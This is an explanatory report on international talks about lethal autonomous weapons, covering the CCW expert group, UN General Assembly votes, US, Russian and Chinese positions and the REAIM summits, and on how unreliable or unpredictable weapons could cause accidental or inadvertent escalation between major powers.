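# Arms-control talks with China and Russia on autonomous weapons, and the risk of unintended escalation from unreliable systems

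## Autonomous weapons, unintended escalation and the forums where states discuss them

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN documents call the lethal kind lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Governments have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss whether to limit these weapons, and the United States, China and Russia all take part. One worry behind the talks is about civilians and the laws of war. Another is that a weapon might do something its owner did not intend and a rival government might retaliate, which could lead to war between major powers.

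### What makes a weapon autonomous

A weapon's autonomy depends on whether a person or the machine picks the target after activation. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980, is a defensive weapon that picks its own targets. Once the crew switches it to automatic mode, its radar searches for incoming missiles and aircraft, its computer identifies which of them threaten the ship, and the gun fires. The crew can stop it, but nobody has to approve a shot, because a missile skimming the sea leaves only seconds to respond.

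The V2U, a Russian attack drone, is a recent offensive example. Ukraine's military intelligence service reported in June 2025 that the drone could search for and select targets by itself, using an onboard computer. This account comes from Russia's enemy, and outsiders can hardly tell how often the drone, rather than an operator, chose the target. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflict zones but not yet in large numbers, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report. The Phalanx targets incoming missiles over open sea, where little else resembles them, whereas a drone searching for targets along a land front encounters civilian cars, decoys and wrecks.

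An AI decision-support system advises people on intelligence, targets or plans but does not itself release a weapon. Israel and the United States used AI targeting systems for tens of thousands of strikes in Gaza and Iran, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of reporting by The Guardian. Such software counts as decision support as long as a person decides on each strike, but speed can weaken that distinction. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war, and a person with only a few seconds to review each proposal may do little more than confirm it.

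After states had spent years on a formal definition of autonomous weapons, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses them in Geneva, adopted one by consensus on 4 September 2026, in paragraph 25 of its report. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Even the Phalanx is a debatable case under this wording. It kills nobody when it shoots down a missile, but it can also fire on a crewed aircraft, and the definition depends on what a system can do.

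In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the blog of the European Journal of International Law, Aurel Sari examines a change in wording. Earlier drafts, such as GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), had required a "functionally integrated" combination. Sari reads that phrase as excluding equipment that merely helps a weapon, such as a weather station whose data a missile battery may use but can fire without. The group's chair maintained that the new phrase means the same thing. Sari doubts this because in a modern network one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. Nobody could then say in advance which machines make up "the weapon", and states might have to put ordinary sensors through the legal review that international law requires for new weapons.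 By contrast, a working paper that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) submitted in August had called the characterization in the group's draft report "workable and principled" and urged states not to weaken it.

### Accidental and inadvertent escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. That definition comes from *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a monograph that RAND, an American research organisation, wrote for the US Air Force after a 2004 war game ran out of control and surprised both players and controllers. Because each side judges for itself what is significant, one side can cross the other's threshold without noticing. Unintended escalation is escalation that no government chose, and it comes in two kinds.

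Inadvertent escalation begins when one side acts deliberately but does not expect the other to see the act as crossing a line. RAND's main example is China's entry into the Korean War in late 1950. After driving the North Korean army out of the South, United Nations forces advanced into North Korea. Officials considered the possibility that China would intervene, but dismissed it. Beijing had tried to signal its intention, but too subtly, and did not realise that Washington had missed the message. Chinese troops then entered the war, and two more years of attrition followed. Historians long thought that the approach to the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, had provoked China, but later work in Chinese records suggests that the line Beijing cared about was the 38th parallel, much further south. To prevent this kind of escalation, each side needs to find out where the other's thresholds lie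 and state its own plainly. Better-built weapons would not have helped in 1950, because the advance went as its commanders intended.

Accidental escalation begins with a malfunction, a mistake or an unauthorised act. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London in error. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities through the winter. A clearer statement of British thresholds would not have prevented the bombing of London, because it was a mistake, but better navigation might have. RAND therefore recommends managing one's own forces through dependable machines, strict rules on when to fire, training and firm command. It also warns that such measures reduce the risk without removing it, citing the political scientist Scott Sagan's record of accidents with American nuclear weapons, which happened despite extraordinary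 care.

The London case also shows that one episode can combine different kinds of escalation. It began with an accident, but two governments then made deliberate choices. RAND adds that reducing the risk of one kind can increase the risk of another. A government that goes out of its way to reassure its rival may look reluctant to fight, and so invite a deliberate attack.

The fullest study of inadvertent escalation is Barry Posen's 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation*, which grew out of his 1982 article *Inadvertent Nuclear War*. Posen asked how a conventional war between NATO and the Soviet bloc would affect Soviet nuclear forces. NATO would attack air-defence radars to protect its aircraft and hunt submarines in the Arctic Ocean. Some of those radars also warned Moscow of nuclear attack, and some of those submarines carried the missiles it would use to retaliate. Soviet leaders might therefore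 have watched their ability to retaliate shrink, feared an American first strike, and used nuclear weapons while they still could. This could happen without any malfunction, because the attacks would undermine crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. The obvious remedy was to tell the other side which attacks would cause alarm, but this was hard to do. RAND notes that Soviet leaders could not have admitted the weakness, although an American academic could point it out.

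An autonomous weapon could contribute to either accidental or inadvertent escalation. The escalation is accidental if the weapon mistakes a rival's patrol boat for an attacking one and fires. It is inadvertent if the weapon works as designed and follows a hostile aircraft across a boundary that the weapon's owner thought unimportant, but the rival treats the crossing as an attack. Better target recognition might not reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation.

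### Reliability, predictability and TEVV

Reliability is the probability that a system performs as designed under stated conditions. Predictability is how well people can foresee what it will do in the conditions where they use it. An old artillery shell that fails to explode one time in ten is unreliable but fairly predictable, since the gunner knows where it will land and what it will do if it works. A drone that correctly recognises tanks in 98 of 100 trials is reliable by that measure, but when it patrols a valley for an hour, the officer who launched it does not know which vehicle it will strike, when, or who will be standing nearby. In an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, the ICRC similarly contrasts "unpredictable" autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is known.

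Reliability is defined for stated conditions, so a figure from a dry test range is weak evidence of how a weapon will perform in fog, under jamming or against trucks painted to fool its camera. If a weapon errs in one engagement out of a thousand, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a thousand engagements is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Copies of the same software may also share a fault, in which case their errors would occur together.

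Militaries try to establish both properties through test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Testing means running the system, or a part of it, under chosen conditions and recording what happens. Evaluation means judging the results, for instance whether an error rate is low enough or which failures matter most. Verification means checking whether engineers built the system to its specification. Validation means checking whether a system that meets its specification suits its intended use. A drone specified to recognise tanks at 500 metres in clear weather passes verification if it does so, but it may still fail validation if the army means to fly it in snow.

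### Three kinds of agreement

A treaty legally binds the states that join it, while a political declaration is a public promise without legal force that is quicker to write and easier to abandon. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has considered both options for years, along with the view that no legal measures are needed beyond existing law.

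A confidence-building measure is a step that lowers the risk of states misreading each other without limiting their arsenals, such as a hotline, advance notice of an exercise, or a rule of conduct for ships that meet at sea. It is defined by its content, so states can write one into a treaty or a declaration, or simply begin to practise it. While a treaty might ban certain autonomous weapons altogether, a confidence-building measure would let both fleets keep their drones and give their admirals a hotline to use when a drone behaves unexpectedly.

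### Who sits where

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons which cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a list from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), shows 128 parties, including the United States, China and Russia. The convention is a framework, and its five protocols contain the rules on weapons. Any party may propose another protocol, and UNODA cites the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as a case in which states banned a weapon before anyone had used it. The parties meet every five years to review the convention. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has worked under them since 2017, after three years of informal expert meetings, and it also admits states outside the convention, international organisations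 and non-governmental groups.

The CCW handles humanitarian questions well because its purpose is humanitarian. Delegates mostly argue about how the laws of war apply and about human control, meaning human judgement over the use of force. The GGE's phrase is "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and states disagree on what it requires. The question of whether a drone could set off a crisis between nuclear powers fits that agenda less well, although the GGE counts international security among its topics.

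The CCW decides by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal (Human Rights Watch, 2021). This rule rests more on custom than on law. The convention provides only that states adopt protocols "in the same manner as this Convention" (Disarmament Insight, 2011), and the rules of procedure allow votes in some situations. In 1980 the delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. By the Second Review Conference in 2001, deciding by consensus had become an established precedent. United Nations papers for that conference include a statement that the parties "have proceeded on the basis of consensus" and had never voted on a decision.

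The consensus rule covers procedure as well as substance. In November 2024 the parties had to meet informally because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted observers (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). The rule also lay behind the outcome of November 2026, when the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years but not to "negotiate" one (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The rule can still be defended, because a text that passes has the assent of the governments that build the weapons, and a majority vote cannot make an unwilling state join a treaty.

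Each of the 193 UN member states has one vote and no veto in the General Assembly and its First Committee, which handles disarmament. In October 2026 the committee approved a resolution containing a call from 163 states to negotiate an instrument, according to the ICRC statement in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Assembly resolutions do not bind states to disarm, but the Assembly can open treaty negotiations over the objections of major powers. It did so for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

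In direct talks, two leaders can quickly settle matters that 128 delegations cannot, and they can discuss crises and hotlines without a humanitarian agenda. But a deal between the United States and China leaves out Russia, and the public may learn of it only second-hand. The public learned second-hand, for example, of the November 2026 understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

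### Four disputed questions

People disagree about whether unreliable autonomous weapons would cause escalation. Those who fear they would can describe how a faulty weapon could lead to a retaliatory strike. Sceptics reply that very few wars have broken out without a government's authorisation, and that leaders who do not want a war can treat a malfunction as an accident rather than an attack. Much depends on whether autonomous systems would leave leaders enough time to make that judgement.

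If testing can prevent autonomous weapons from causing unintended escalation, careful armed forces could remove most of the danger on their own, and a treaty would add little. But if battle keeps producing conditions that no test included, or if a weapon can cross an escalation threshold while working perfectly, a government could test thoroughly and still end up in a wider war it did not intend.

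Limits on autonomy may be harder to verify than limits on missiles, which inspectors can count. Autonomy may depend on a software setting, and a drone can look the same from outside whether a person or a program picks its targets. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither Washington nor Beijing has explained how anyone would monitor the Trump–Xi understanding.

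The United States, China and Russia might each accept a limit on autonomous weapons that required no sacrifice. They would find it harder to agree to give up a weapon that each expects the other two to build, even if doing so would make all three safer.

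## The case for a binding treaty

International humanitarian law, the body of rules on the conduct of war, requires armed forces to attack only military targets and to call off an attack that would do excessive harm to civilians. None of its treaties mentions autonomous weapons by name, so states could disagree about how the general rules apply, as António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, argued in October 2023. In the ICRC's *Joint call by the UN Secretary General and the President*, they asked governments to finish negotiating a binding instrument by 2026. Without a specific rule, an army that tests a drone well and releases it over suitable terrain can claim to be following the law, even if another army thinks officers must know what the drone will hit.

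Guterres and Spoljaric repeated the appeal in August 2026, writing that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning the autonomous targeting of humans by machines, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that they also said even arms manufacturers had asked for more clarity about the law. They did not ask for a blanket ban, and neither organisation had confirmed that anyone had used such weapons in battle, as PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* points out. However, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, wrote in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that armed forces were already deploying the weapons, for example in Ukraine. Supporters want rules whether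 or not the weapons are already in use, because armies give up a weapon less readily once they have trained with it and planned around it.

The humanitarian argument starts from how an autonomous weapon finds its target. A soldier with a rifle chooses a particular person to shoot, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon supplies a description, such as the shape and heat of a tank, and the weapon strikes whatever its sensors match to it. The user therefore has to judge whether the attack will be lawful before knowing exactly when and where it will happen. People are harder to describe than tanks, because the law protects a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded and a farmer who carries a rifle against thieves, but both may look much like fighters to a camera. Human Rights Watch (2026), writing with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, adds that software may be biased against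 some groups and that it may be hard to hold anyone accountable for an unlawful killing.

### What the treaty would prohibit and what it would regulate

The ICRC proposes to prohibit some autonomous weapons and limit the use of the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. The Mexican newspaper Excélsior reports in *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* that the ban would cover two classes. The first is unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose effects people cannot adequately foresee or control. A clear example is a drone that keeps learning during its mission, because it might change what it counts as a target after its last test. The second is anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which are designed or used to attack people directly. This would outlaw a drone that hunted infantry by itself, however accurate it was. The ICRC would regulate rather than ban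 a weapon that targeted tanks, even though it would also kill their crews, because its target is a vehicle and not a person.

For the weapons that remained lawful, the ICRC wants four main kinds of limit:

- Targets: only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or incoming missiles.
- Duration, area and scale: bounds on how long a weapon searches, how much ground it covers and how many attacks it makes, so that its user can still judge the particular attack.
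- Situations: use only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- Human supervision: people who can watch the weapon, intervene and switch it off in time.

The Phalanx gun would meet most of these limits when defending a warship from missiles at sea, where there are usually few civilians.

Limits on duration and area have a large effect because their effects multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone looking for military trucks meets one similar civilian truck for every ten square kilometres it watches for an hour. If it searches 40 square kilometres for two hours, it meets about eight civilian trucks. If it mistakes one in a hundred for a target, and the errors are independent, the chance that it attacks at least one is 1 − 0.99⁸, or nearly 8 percent. If the army restricts it to ten square kilometres for half an hour, with the same software, it meets half a truck on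 average and the chance falls to about 0.5 percent. An army could therefore lower the risk without waiting for better target recognition, although it would need to launch more drones to search the same ground.

Supporters of the two-tier approach disagree about what to prohibit. Germany, which promotes the approach with France, would ban weapons completely outside human control and regulate weapons with autonomous functions, its foreign ministry said in Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a copy of a report by the German news site heise online. This ban is much narrower than the ICRC's, since few armies want a weapon they cannot direct at all. The elements the GGE adopted in September 2026 include restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, but the group had not taken up a ban on anti-personnel systems. Stop Killer Robots considers this a critical omission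 and wants negotiators to correct it. A treaty that closely followed the GGE's elements would therefore leave out part of what its strongest supporters want.

### The security argument

A ban on unpredictable weapons would also lower the risk of accidental escalation. If a navy cannot foresee what its patrol drones will do near a rival's ships, its government cannot honestly promise that they won't fire. If one does fire, the government may not know whether to apologise for a fault or defend a justified shot. The ICRC's other proposed limits would also help, since a limit on area could keep a drone away from a disputed border and a limit on targets could stop it from attacking a crewed warship. These rules would do less about inadvertent escalation, which can happen when a weapon works as intended. The GGE's text is weaker than the ICRC's proposal on unpredictable weapons. According to Human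 Rights Watch, it lost its references to predictability and reliability in September 2026 after objections from states including Russia and the United States.

Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, set out the security case in "Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability", a 2017 article in the journal *Survival*. Autonomous weapons are attractive because they can react at once, whereas a remotely piloted drone needs a radio link and must wait for its operator. But Altmann and Sauer argue that this speed weakens crisis stability. If both sides have such weapons close to each other in a crisis, each may fear that it will lose its forces if it waits even briefly. They describe two opposing swarms whose programs react to each other within seconds. If one swarm mistook a glint of sunlight for a rocket launch, it could start an exchange of fire before any officer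 understood what was happening. The two sides could not check in advance how their swarms would interact, because rivals do not let each other test against their software.

The swarm example shows a gap in a ban on unpredictable weapons. Each swarm might behave predictably in its own army's trials but unpredictably when it meets the other, so a regulator who assessed each weapon separately would approve both. Negotiators could close part of the gap by requiring weapons to behave predictably against an enemy's autonomous weapons too, but hardly any weapon could meet that requirement, and the ban would then cover far more than the ICRC seems to intend. Limits on where the swarms may operate look more practical, since swarms that never come near each other cannot interact.

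Supporters also argue that autonomous weapons would make governments more willing to use force. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) quotes a passage from the 2025 General Assembly resolution in which states expressed concern about an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. A president who sends machines across a border instead of soldiers does not have to weigh deaths on his own side. But the effect on escalation is uncertain. A government may send a drone where it would never have sent a pilot, but it also has less reason to retaliate if a rival shoots down the drone than if a pilot had died. The argument about thresholds is therefore stronger evidence for more small uses of force than for more large wars.

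The third worry, an arms race, comes from the same competition for speed. Altmann and Sauer pointed out that much of the technology is civilian and spreads easily, so a country that gains an advantage from it will probably not keep it for long. Each government then has a reason to field its weapons early, perhaps before it has finished testing them. A treaty could help by assuring each government that the others were holding back too. Guterres and Spoljaric appealed to this interest in 2023, saying that international red lines "will benefit all States", as quoted in UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*. But the assurance only works if the countries in the race join the treaty and believe each other.

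### How many states support a treaty

The General Assembly's First Committee has voted on a resolution about autonomous weapons every autumn since 2023, and the full Assembly votes on it again in December. The counts below give votes in favour, against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
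| 2026 | 163–5–9 | due in December |

Russia voted against the resolution every year from 2023 to 2026. The United States voted for it in 2023 and 2024 and against it in 2025 and 2026. The United States also turned against a separate resolution on military AI in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. China abstained on the first resolution in 2023, according to the United Nations record of the committee's vote, and Excélsior lists it among the nine countries that abstained on 29 October 2026. Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against the resolution that day, along with the United States and Russia.

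Small changes in the totals mean little, since some delegations miss one vote and attend the next. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*, a forum post, records that Botswana, Grenada and three other states added their votes in the full Assembly in 2024. The content of the resolutions changed more than the totals did. In 2023 states asked the Secretary-General for a report. A year later they set up talks in New York, which for the first time would include all states, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). In 2025 they called on the GGE to complete its elements with a view to future negotiations, and in 2026 they urged states to negotiate. Support in the committee has held up as the resolutions have become more demanding, even though the United States, which has the largest military budget,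 changed sides.

A vote for a resolution commits a government to very little, so fewer governments support more specific steps. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries that had expressed support for a legally binding instrument. By early September, 76 states had backed a move to negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch, and 70 of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its 128 members. This group has grown quickly from 42 countries in September 2025, when Brazil told the GGE on their behalf that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Two months later it had 46 countries, including some that had declared a military interest in autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025).

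Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations before the CCW's review conference in November 2026, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted the parties to allow one year for negotiations, but the conference did not authorise them.

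### Negotiating without consensus

Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) argues that the consensus rule is the main reason for the lack of progress and that India, Israel, Russia and the United States have exploited it. Supporters of a treaty have three ways around the rule, which differ in how far they move outside the CCW.

Under Article 8 of the convention, the Secretary-General asks all the parties for their views on a written proposal for a new protocol, and must call a negotiating conference if a majority, currently 65, agree. Stop Killer Robots recommended this route in case the review conference failed. The 70 parties that supported negotiations in September would be enough if at least 65 of them were willing to proceed against the wishes of the United States and Russia. But Article 8 may only postpone the problem, because either country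 could attend the conference and insist that it had a veto over the final text, citing the precedent of 1980, when states adopted the convention without a vote.

The General Assembly can adopt a treaty by majority vote. It did so with the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international arms sales, after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus at the negotiating conference in March 2013. Supporters took the finished text to the Assembly a few days later, and it passed by a large majority. The United States voted in favour, Russia and China abstained, and China joined the treaty in 2020. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could try the same with a text from the GGE. The precedent is encouraging, but it fits autonomous weapons less well. Most arms exporters had helped to write the Arms Trade Treaty and could accept it, whereas Russia and the United States oppose binding rules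 on autonomous weapons in principle.

Campaigners most often cite landmines and cluster munitions as precedents. In May 1996 the CCW's members agreed to restrict anti-personnel mines but not to ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate a ban, and they signed a treaty in Ottawa in December 1997, fourteen months after their first meeting. The negotiators could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote, so they could refuse the exceptions the United States wanted, and it did not sign. Norway began a similar process for cluster munitions in February 2007, and states adopted a treaty in May 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. Both processes were fast because governments that wanted a ban wrote the rules, which is also why the main military powers stayed out.

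A separate treaty can also make it harder to agree on anything weaker. In 2011 the United States, Russia and China supported a CCW protocol that would have banned older cluster munitions and allowed newer ones. About fifty states, many of them members of the 2008 treaty, rejected it because they thought it would make the newer weapons acceptable again. Humanitarian groups considered the rejection a success, but it left the three powers without any specific international limit on cluster munitions.

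Critics object that a treaty without the main producers would regulate the countries that matter least. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, a specialist in internet governance who observed the Geneva talks, told heise that there is no legal route without political will. He expects little to change while the leading AI powers believe they can win the race, though he thinks a scare like the Cuban missile crisis might move them. Georgia Hinds, a legal expert at the ICRC, rejects the idea that every state must support negotiations before they begin. According to Head Topics, she argues that disarmament treaties create a stigma that reaches beyond their members, affects exports and sends signals to industry.

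There is some evidence for Hinds's reply. Textron, the last American company making cluster munitions, stopped in 2016, saying that the political climate had made it difficult to get approval for foreign sales. The United States was not bound by the treaty banning cluster munitions, but many of its possible customers and their banks were, or were under pressure to act as if they were. The example of anti-personnel mines is less clear. The United States stopped exporting them in 1992, five years before the Ottawa treaty, so the treaty cannot have been the cause, although the same campaign against mines may have contributed to both.

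The stigma has weakened where governments fear a major war. Russia has used mines and cluster munitions extensively in Ukraine, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, announced in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty. A similar stigma against autonomous weapons would probably be harder to maintain, because armies expect more from them than they did from mines, and a changed software setting is less visible than a minefield.

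These setbacks weaken the security case for a treaty outside the CCW more than the humanitarian case. If a treaty stops fifty armies from buying drones that hunt people, it protects civilians in the wars those armies fight, whether or not the great powers sign. The risk of escalation between American and Chinese fleets, however, depends on what those two governments do, and a treaty that neither has joined could influence them only through their allies, suppliers and public opinion.

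## The American and Russian cases against new binding rules

The United States and Russia both maintain that the law of war needs no new treaty on autonomous weapons. Washington argues mainly that these weapons can be more accurate than the alternatives and that a careful army can test them. Moscow argues mainly that states have the right to decide for themselves how to control their weapons. Better evidence about testing might therefore change an American official's mind, but it would hardly affect the Russian argument.

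### The American view of existing law

The United States set out its case most fully in 2024, in a submission to the UN Secretary-General. It argued that humanitarian law applies to every weapon and does not forbid a weapon from selecting a target. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades without legal controversy, including the Phalanx, the Patriot air-defence system and missiles that lock on to a target after launch. In its view, the law also binds people rather than machines, so the officer who launches a drone, not the drone, must judge whether an attack would do excessive harm to civilians. An earlier US working paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), says that even simple automation can help the officer, for example when engineers program a weapon to operate only within certain geographic boundaries.

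The United States accepts that states should spell out how the law applies. In 2023 it joined Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea and the United Kingdom in submitting *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* to the GGE. By 2025 the text had eleven sponsors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The articles prohibit weapons designed to target civilians, weapons whose attacks would invariably do excessive harm, and weapons whose commanders would not be responsible for their attacks. Outside these prohibitions, a soldier may rely on a machine to choose targets if he acts in good faith and with due diligence. Whether he may lawfully do so in a given case may depend on how well he can expect the weapon to perform, what alternatives he has and how urgent the situation is. The United States wanted states to finish this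 work before asking whether the law has any gaps.

Critics reply that states cannot agree on what the existing law requires. SIPRI (2021), a peace research institute in Stockholm, found that governments and experts still disputed how far that law limits autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2021) recorded that Ecuador told the Geneva talks a binding instrument was the best way to clear this up, and that Austria also asked for binding rules.

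Another problem with the due-diligence test is that if a well-tested drone destroys a bus full of civilians, an officer who relied on it in good faith and with proper care has probably committed no crime. The United States says that a weapon's automatic logs could make it easier to hold people to account. The logs would help investigators work out what happened, but they cannot make anyone guilty if nobody broke the law. American lawyers could fairly answer that the same is true when a pilot makes an honest mistake.

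A more serious objection, for anyone worried about war between major powers, is that existing law does not solve the problem of escalation. Humanitarian law governs whom armed forces may attack and with what care, not how a rival will react to a lawful attack. Suppose two navies are exchanging fire around a disputed reef, and both want to keep the fighting there. One navy's drone follows the other's missile boat 50 kilometres up the coast and sinks it. The boat is a military target, no civilian dies, and the drone has passed its legal review. The other government may still conclude that its enemy has decided to widen the war.

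Other law, above all the UN Charter, applies to the decision to use force, but the GGE's text of September 2026 covers it less than earlier drafts did. According to IANS, an Indian news agency, Human Rights Watch said that Russia and the United States had weakened the text, whose legal framework narrowed from international law in general to humanitarian law.

### Accuracy, testing and distrust of rivals

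The United States also argues, in its 2018 working paper *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, that a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. Software that combines data from several sensors may mistake fewer civilians for fighters. A weapon that can strike a chosen point on a target from a chosen angle may need a smaller warhead. Commanders can also wait and gather more information if better sensors and defences mean they need not shoot at once. On this view, a ban would leave armies using older "dumb" weapons that kill more bystanders. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, Washington added that nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be indiscriminate, according to Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци*, a Bulgarian summary of a Newsweek report.

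Most of these benefits do not depend on letting the machine pick the target. A missile that homes in on a building chosen by a pilot can be very accurate, and software that warns an officer about nearby civilians only supports the officer's decision. A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would allow both. The American argument is stronger where a person has no time to decide, as in missile defence, but the ICRC's proposal would leave most of those weapons lawful. The long record of the Phalanx and the Patriot is a poor guide to newer uses. In March the ICRC (2026) warned of a trend towards loosening the constraints on where armies use autonomous weapons and what they attack with them. The ICRC's Georgia Hinds told Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) that better technology cannot fix the ethical problem of an algorithm determining who lives and dies.

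Washington would rely on each country's own reviews and tests to keep the weapons safe. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, and engineers must test them in realistic conditions. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and avoids the word "control" because, according to the 2024 submission, an operator who presses a button every time a computer recommends a strike can control a weapon while exercising little judgment. The submission adds that an officer who uses automation for routine tasks may have less control but judge better, because he has time to understand the situation.

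But a rival cannot observe most American testing, so it gets little reassurance from it. The United States is not a party to the 1977 protocol that obliges states to review new weapons, so its reviews rest largely on its own policy, which a president can change. Donald Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, and the Pentagon had not released the new version by late September. American diplomats also undercut their own argument that month by helping to remove predictability and reliability from the GGE's text. They and their Russian colleagues also removed a requirement that people review targets identified by AI, according to a Washington Post report that IANS relayed. A government that trusts its tests could easily have accepted a standard of reliability. Perhaps the United States did not want other states to judge whether its weapons met the standard.

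Distrust of rivals is the other reason for opposing a ban. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress and was led by former Google head Eric Schmidt, argued against one in 2021. It feared that Russia and China would not hold their weapons to the "same rigorous testing and ethical code" as the US military, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. Opposes Autonomous Weapons Ban, Cites 'What About China' Argument*. In its November 2026 paper, the government argues more mildly that a treaty would create separate legal regimes because it would bind only the states that ratified it. It proposes five more years of work on a non-binding instrument, which it says states could adopt and update more quickly. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch rejected that timetable, saying that states can agree on treaties in 15 months, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія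 не зняла заперечень*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Guardian.

A government that would break a treaty would presumably ignore a code of conduct too. But if rivals cheat on a code, the United States will not have given up any weapons in the meantime. That is a reason to be careful about signing a ban, especially one that nobody can verify, but it is not evidence that a code would make Russian or Chinese weapons safer.

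### The Political Declaration and the REAIM summits

Washington promoted voluntary rules for several years. At the Geneva talks in December 2021, the American official Josh Dorosin proposed a non-binding code of conduct, as NDTV's *US Rejects "Killer Robots" Agreement; Proposes Code Of Conduct At UN* reports. In February 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. According to Breaking Defense (2023), the State Department said then that it was too early to negotiate a treaty because states still disagreed about which weapons they were discussing and what the problem was.

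The declaration covers all military uses of AI and contains ten measures. Governments that endorse it promise to test the safety, security and effectiveness of each system within well-defined uses and throughout its life. They also promise to document how they built it, so that their own defence staff can audit it, and to include safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These measures address accidental escalation fairly directly, since an error by a patrol drone is less likely to lead to fighting if its crew can switch it off. By March 2025, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. None of the measures allows one country to check whether another has done the tests.

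The declaration debuted at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series started by the Netherlands and South Korea. Each summit has produced a separate non-binding document. The table draws on RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a research institute in Singapore, and on a list of endorsing states in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

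| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | more than 50 | yes | yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | more than 60 | yes | no |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 | no | no |

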